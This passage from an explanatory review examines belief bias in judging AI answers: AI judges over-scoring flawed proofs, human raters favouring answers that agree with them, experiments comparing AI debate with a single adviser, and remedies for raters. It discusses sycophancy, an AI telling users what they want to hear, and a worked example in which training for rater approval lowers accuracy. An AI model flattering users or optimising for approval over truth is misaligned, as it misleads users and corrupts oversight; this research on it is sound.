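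A better test would use problems that the judge gets wrong. Researchers could give it equally flawed solutions, some ending in the correct answer and some in the judge's own mistaken answer. If it approved more of the solutions ending in its own answer, it would be showing belief bias in the ordinary sense, because it could not be relying on knowledge of the correct answer. The same experiment would help explain another result of the audit. Qwen3.6 approved 71% of the wrong answers carried through the reasoning when they were within 1% of the right number, but only 26% when they were more than twice the right number. It may have approved answers close to its own rough estimate, or the larger changes may just have made the arithmetic look stranger.

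### Better grading

Cai and colleagues tested two instructions, one telling judges to decide conservatively and the other asking them to answer the question before looking at the proposed answer. On average, both made judges reject more wrong answers when persuasive explanations were present, but the effect varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction made Gemma 3-12B reject 22.7 percentage points more wrong answers and InternVL3.5-8B reject 1 point fewer, so a developer would have to test it on the particular judge.

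Giving the judge something to check the reasoning against has worked better. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) asked five experts to mark 435 proofs from 0 to 7. AI models had written the proofs for problems from six leading competitions. Many of the problems ask for a proof of a given statement, so they have no final answer to match. The researchers then had several AI judges mark the same proofs with different kinds of help. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3.

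| What the judge had | Average error, in points | Average over-scoring, in points | Within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Also a reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 | 65% |
| Also a marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 73% |
| Also both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 77% |

Without help, o3 marked proofs almost a point too high on average. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, its overmarking and undermarking cancelled out. It gave lower marks to poor proofs and higher marks to good ones than it had without them. Stricter marking alone would have lowered both, so o3 had become better at telling good proofs from poor ones.

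Ma and colleagues called their best judge ProofGrader. It uses o3 with both kinds of help and combines five separate markings, for an average error of 0.93 points. Its larger mistakes were roughly balanced, with too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%, so appearance no longer pushed the average mark upwards. Appearance could still win marks, as some of the overmarked proofs followed the expected structure or used sophisticated methods although a central claim was false.

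Weaker judges remained less accurate than o3 even with help. GPT-4o over-scored proofs by 2.6 points without help and by 1.8 points with both kinds of help. o3 agreed less closely with the experts when it was given a different marking scheme from theirs, so part of its accuracy came from using the same scheme as they did.

The method works only if somebody already has a good solution. Solutions are easy to find for old competition problems, but open research questions, where a reliable judge would be most useful, have none. For other kinds of answer, developers can still measure how much the reasoning affects their judge's scores. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend testing the judge on several hundred solutions with damaged reasoning and correct answers before using its scores, and publishing how many it approves. In their own work, the judges used about a sixth as much computing for this test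 as for the main evaluation.

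## Human raters of AI answers, 2023 to 2026

A rater may prefer one AI answer to another because of its accuracy, its reasons, its tone, or how well it fits what the rater already thought. Preference data, the records of such choices that developers train on, generally don't include what the rater believed beforehand. Researchers have therefore looked at whether the preferred answer agrees with the view the user expressed, which is visible in the data.

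### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from all 23 features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as accurate as a large preference model trained on the same data.

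Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The study became a standard reference for the idea that human ratings encourage sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

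Sharma and colleagues also asked raters to choose between answers that corrected a user and answers that agreed. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote questions in which a user stated one of them. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed convincingly. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The researchers did not record whether the crowdworkers themselves believed the misconceptions. Those who chose the agreeing answer may have already believed the misconception, or they may have found the answer persuasive, especially since the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

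A larger analysis suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak overall and varies a lot between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI model score how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table shows how often, in percent, raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user.

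| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 |

Raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A developer would want some of these choices, since a rater who prefers agreement with a true claim may simply prefer the truth. For valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

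Invalid claims are a better test. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who typed the question themselves, so the user's claim is often the rater's own opinion. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. The Chatbot Arena difference is therefore probably the closest preference data come to showing belief bias, but it does not measure it, because the two answers usually come from different models and may differ in many ways besides agreement.

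### Debate and advice on COVID-19 claims

Experimenters can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people what they think before they see any AI output. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 to judge factual claims about it. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

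Participants first judged each claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They judged the claim again after three rounds of debate or advice from GPT-4o. In the debates, two copies of the model argued opposite sides. In the advice sessions, a single copy argued for a side assigned by the researchers, which was wrong about half the time. Participants could question the models, and the models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after.

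| Participants | Debate, before | Debate, after | One adviser, before | One adviser, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, while the single adviser lowered it for mainstream participants and raised it for sceptical ones. But the comparison between debate and advice isn't fair, because the debate participants were more practised and probably more careful. Everyone did the advice sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well.

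The two groups were about equally accurate at the start, which shows that their general beliefs were of little help in judging individual claims. One claim was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, which participants couldn't judge from their opinions about masks. A participant's first verdict on a claim is a better indication of their prior.

Rahman and colleagues report the results of the advice sessions separately according to whether the adviser argued for or against the participant's first verdict. Their percentages are enough to calculate discriminability and the criterion. In the next table, "accepted" means the participant's final verdict was the one the adviser argued for.

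| | Adviser agreed with first verdict | Adviser disagreed with first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right, accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Adviser wrong, accepted | 81% | 51% |
| d′ | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Criterion, c | −1.07 | −0.34 |

People were much more willing to accept an adviser who agreed with them. The difference in the criterion is about five standard errors, if the 448 sessions are treated as independent. The difference in d′ is about one standard error, so these data don't show whether people were also worse at noticing when an adviser who agreed with them was wrong.

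None of this proves that participants were biased, because they were judging whether a claim was true, and a prior should affect that judgement. They may have given their priors too little weight. In sessions where the adviser disagreed, participants' first verdicts were right 62.8% of the time. They switched in about 60% of these sessions, and their final verdicts were right only 58.7% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by ignoring every adviser who contradicted them. Participants who switched this often were not resisting strongly, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that disagreement often makes people resist.

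### Starting from a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Participants first chose between two general statements, one true and one false, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft.

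They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false one. The specific choice matched the general belief about two thirds of the time.

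About half the participants began with the false general belief. Carro and colleagues arranged this by choosing topics on which people were divided and, where the split was uneven, randomly removing responses from the larger group. An even split lets an experiment measure both how often AI arguments mislead people who start out right and how often they correct people who start out wrong. Keeping the split even in every condition also makes the conditions easier to compare, and high accuracy at the end is less likely to reflect what people already knew.

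In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two specific statements over three rounds. In another condition, a single adviser argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one. In a third, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. In the last two conditions, people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed the question in a chat room, either with other people or with two AI models that argued opposite sides. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

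| Condition | True general belief | False general belief | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 60.4 → 58.3 | 37.5 → 34.4 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Debate | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
| Debate, then a related question | 73.2 → 70.7 | 31.3 → 47.9 | 50.6 → 58.4 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 66.2 → 72.7 → 71.4 | 30.0 → 48.0 → 48.0 | 52.0 → 63.0 → 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with AI | 64.9 → 66.7 → 70.2 | 33.3 → 39.6 → 41.7 | 50.5 → 54.3 → 57.1 |

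Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, and advice lowered it by 2.5. Debate was the only one of the five conditions with a statistically significant change after correction for the number of tests. People who began with the false general belief gained the most from debate, though most of them still chose the false statement afterwards.

The comparison with the single adviser is weaker than it appears from these figures. The 92 people in the debate condition started at 41.3%, well below chance, and so had more mistakes to correct than the 80 who had an adviser. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. People also read the debates but exchanged messages with the adviser, so the difference in format could have affected the results.

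Of the people whose first answer was wrong, 35% corrected it after a debate and 41% after talking to an adviser. Of those whose first answer was right, 11% abandoned it after a debate and 44% after talking to an adviser. The two methods were about equally good at correcting mistakes, but debate did better overall because it rarely led people to abandon a right answer. In the COVID-19 study too, at every level of starting confidence, debate turned fewer right answers into wrong ones than advice did, and the two differed little in how many wrong answers they corrected.

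We would expect this if people tend to go along with whoever is speaking, because a debater always faces an opponent, while nobody argues against an adviser who defends the wrong answer. The result also depends on giving people an adviser who is often wrong, which is a harsher test than using an AI system that usually tells the truth.

Confidence rose by 16 points after advice, although accuracy did not improve, and by 10 points after debate. In the debate conditions, more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled the results for people who had read a debate about the question they answered. Of these people, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. A developer could therefore discard less confident verdicts, but the highest threshold the researchers tried would remove nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

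The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. Few people have strong feelings about the topics, so debate may help less for someone who has argued about a subject for years. Participants said which statement was true but didn't rate the arguments, so we can't tell whether people who kept a false belief thought the case against it was poor, or good but not good enough.

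### Advice that confirms or contradicts

Other researchers have varied whether the AI agrees with the person's first choice. In *What's the Difference?*, an experiment on self-diagnosis, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people short descriptions of a patient's symptoms.

Participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard a recorded AI voice recommend the same diagnosis or a different one, and then chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the voice contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed.

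Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a rational patient would show the same pattern, because someone whose adviser agrees with them has no reason to switch. The researchers also didn't treat any diagnosis as the correct one, so nobody can say whether the people who switched should have. Confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after contradiction, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

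Two earlier studies they describe are closer to belief bias. In one, mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw an AI recommendation. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy when it matched their own diagnosis. In the other, pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers called false confirmation.

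A change of verdict is also a crude measure, because it misses a drop from 90% sure to 60% sure. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, therefore had 304 people mark their belief on a slider before and after reading an AI response. The largest changes followed detailed responses in a moderately confident tone. Very confident responses also shifted people's beliefs but made fewer of them switch sides. A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on.

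In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Their adviser was GPT-3.5, whose own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions, though participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model, and gave a new probability. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

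Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always copying the model. If a model is right three times out of four on two-option questions, its answer should multiply a person's odds on that answer by 3, which is its likelihood ratio. On average, people who hadn't read the opposing arguments moved towards the model's answer as if the ratio were about 5, and those who had read them moved as if it were about 2.9. Opposing arguments therefore seem to have brought people's trust closer to the level the model's accuracy justified, although the final probabilities of those who read them were slightly less accurate overall.

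### The cost to training

Suppose raters' first opinions are right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on all 100. Raters who approve only the answers they expected will approve 80 and reject the 20 that could have corrected them. If the developer then trains the AI until it always gives the answer raters approve, approval will rise from 80% to 100% while accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, and a developer who tracks only approval will think the training has worked.

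The same habit is useful when the AI makes mistakes. The next table is based on the assumptions that the raters and the AI make mistakes independently and that raters still approve only what they expected.

| AI right on | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| 80 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 95 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

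If the AI is right on only 70 of 100 questions, raters who rely on their prior beliefs catch 24 of its 30 mistakes but also reject 14 correct answers. Of the 62 answers they approve, 90% are right. If the AI is right on 95, most of the answers they reject are correct. This happens whenever the AI is more accurate than the raters' first opinions, so raters who would improve a weaker system can hold this one back.

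Recchia and colleagues found signs of this change in data from an earlier experiment, in which people working with an AI model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. This suggests that many of them answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

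Real raters are less stubborn than those in the example. In the COVID-19 advice sessions, people accepted 75% of correct answers that contradicted them. At that rate, they would reject 5 of the answers in the example instead of all 20. A model trained on many raters' choices could still learn the correct answer to a question if most raters accepted it. The damage would be greatest where most raters firmly hold the same false belief.

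It is also uncertain how much of a preference for agreement survives training. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during one stage of training Anthropic's Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Using the same preference model to pick the best of several answers reduced other kinds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately only about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played these values down, even though the researchers had picked values likely to cause problems.

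### A study that would measure the effect

A proper test of belief bias in raters would need questions whose answers the researchers know and arguments whose strength they can calculate. Researchers could use laptop repair records, because the repairer eventually finds out which part had failed. A logged error that is 20 times as likely when the memory is faulty as when it is sound (a likelihood ratio of 20) would be a strong argument for faulty memory, and an error that is equally likely in both cases (a ratio of 1) would be a worthless one. Some laptops with the first kind of error turn out to have sound memory, which gives researchers strong arguments for wrong answers. They could then use equal numbers of strong and weak arguments for right answers and for wrong ones.

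Each rater would first give a probability for each diagnosis, ideally some days before reading the answer and mixed in with other questions, so that they feel less pressure to be consistent. They would then read one answer with one argument, chosen at random, and say whether the argument supports the diagnosis and how probable the diagnosis is now. Some raters should get only one of these questions, to check whether asking both changes their responses.

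For the question about support, researchers would calculate d′ and the criterion separately for raters with low, middling and high priors. A criterion that falls as the prior rises would be a sign of belief bias, and a falling d′ would mean that belief also makes raters less accurate. With 400 raters judging eight answers each, and equal numbers of believed and doubted conclusions, the standard error of the difference in d′ would be about 0.09. The study could then probably detect a difference of 0.3, though it would need somewhat more raters because ratings from the same person aren't independent.

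The question about probability needs a different analysis, because the prior ought to count. Researchers could fit this equation:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

For a rater who follows Bayes' rule, a and b both equal 1. A value of a above 1 suggests that the rater is counting the prior twice, and the readers who did so when judging a test would have an a of about 1.3. Random error in the recorded priors would lower a, so each prior would be worth asking for more than once. Researchers should also compare the raters' probabilities with those calculated from the repair records rather than with the outcomes, because the experiment deliberately makes strong arguments as common for wrong answers as for right ones.

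Even with this design, higher ratings from raters who expect faulty memory could reflect knowledge instead of bias, because those raters may know more about laptops. Researchers could address this by changing what raters expect, for example by telling a random half of them that the manufacturer has recalled this model's memory chips.

No published study of human raters appears to do all of this, but each experiment below does some of it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate the logic of news comments with and without fallacies.

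| Study | Recorded a prior | Varied argument quality | Varied correctness | Asked about support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Verdict and confidence | No | Yes | No |
| Carro and colleagues | Choice and confidence | No | Yes | No |
| Recchia and colleagues | Probability | No | Yes | No |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Choice and confidence | No | No | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

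In the debate experiments, the correct side probably also had the better arguments, because the truth is usually easier to argue for. A person who moved to the right answer may have recognised a better argument or just learned a fact. Sun and colleagues' test of school mathematics comes closer to the full design, since people solved the problems before grading the solutions. But the solutions with right answers had different kinds of flaw from those with wrong answers, and nobody asked the graders for a probability. The experiments on political arguments recorded people's beliefs and varied the quality of the arguments, but the questions being argued had no right answers.

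### Remedies

Recording a rater's prior belief takes little effort, but it has to be done before the rater reads the answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human judgements of how plausible the answers to common-sense questions were for *Arguments that Alter Minds*. On average, AI-written arguments for an answer raised its plausibility ratings, and arguments against it lowered them. A rater who states a prior belief after reading the argument will therefore report something closer to their updated belief.

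Recording raters' initial opinions also makes their approvals more useful. In the COVID-19 advice sessions, people who had agreed with the adviser from the start accepted its position 90% of the time when it was right and 81% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The ratio was about 1.5 for people who had started out disagreeing. A developer could therefore give more weight to approval from raters who had expected a different answer. But there is little reason to think that writing down an initial opinion reduces bias by itself, and a rater who has committed to an opinion may defend it more stubbornly.

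Asking separately about support and truth is a sensible precaution, but none of these studies tested whether it reduces belief bias in raters of AI answers. Nahar and colleagues' participants could judge logic when asked about it directly. On a five-point scale, they gave sound comments an average of 3.84, and gave fallacious ones 2.40 when they knew nothing about the author. But the same fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when they were labelled as written by a person. People evidently use other clues even when they are asked clearly about logic, and in the experiments on political arguments, participants' beliefs still affected their ratings when they were asked only about support.

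Hiding the final answer while raters check the steps would remove one of those clues, but none of these researchers tried it with people. It may not help much on easy problems, where raters can work out the answer themselves. In Sun and colleagues' study, a right answer made little difference to participants' marks, so hiding it would probably have changed little. Hiding the answer seems more promising for long solutions to problems that raters can't solve but have a hunch about. Raters would still need to see the answer afterwards to say whether they think it is right.

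Opposing arguments have the best evidence behind them. Debate improved accuracy in both studies that tested it on people, mainly by keeping them from rejecting right answers. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments for both answers did better on questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall. Opposing arguments are therefore most useful when the AI is often wrong, and may help raters little when it is nearly always right. Looking answers up online is not a reliable substitute. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing so, even when the answers were wrong.

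Panels can help if their members make different mistakes. If three raters are each right on 80 of 100 questions and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right on about 90. If they share the same 20 misconceptions, the majority will be wrong on those 20. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and counted the majority verdict. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence.

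The groups' starting beliefs mattered more than the voting method. In simple majority votes, groups reached 83% when most members had begun with the true general belief and 42% when most had begun with the false one. Discussion with other people or with AI models added almost nothing beyond the debate itself. With AI judges, discussion improved panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but not panels made up of copies of one model. Carro and colleagues did not run the equivalent test with people, which would compare panels of raters with opposing starting beliefs to panels of like-minded raters.
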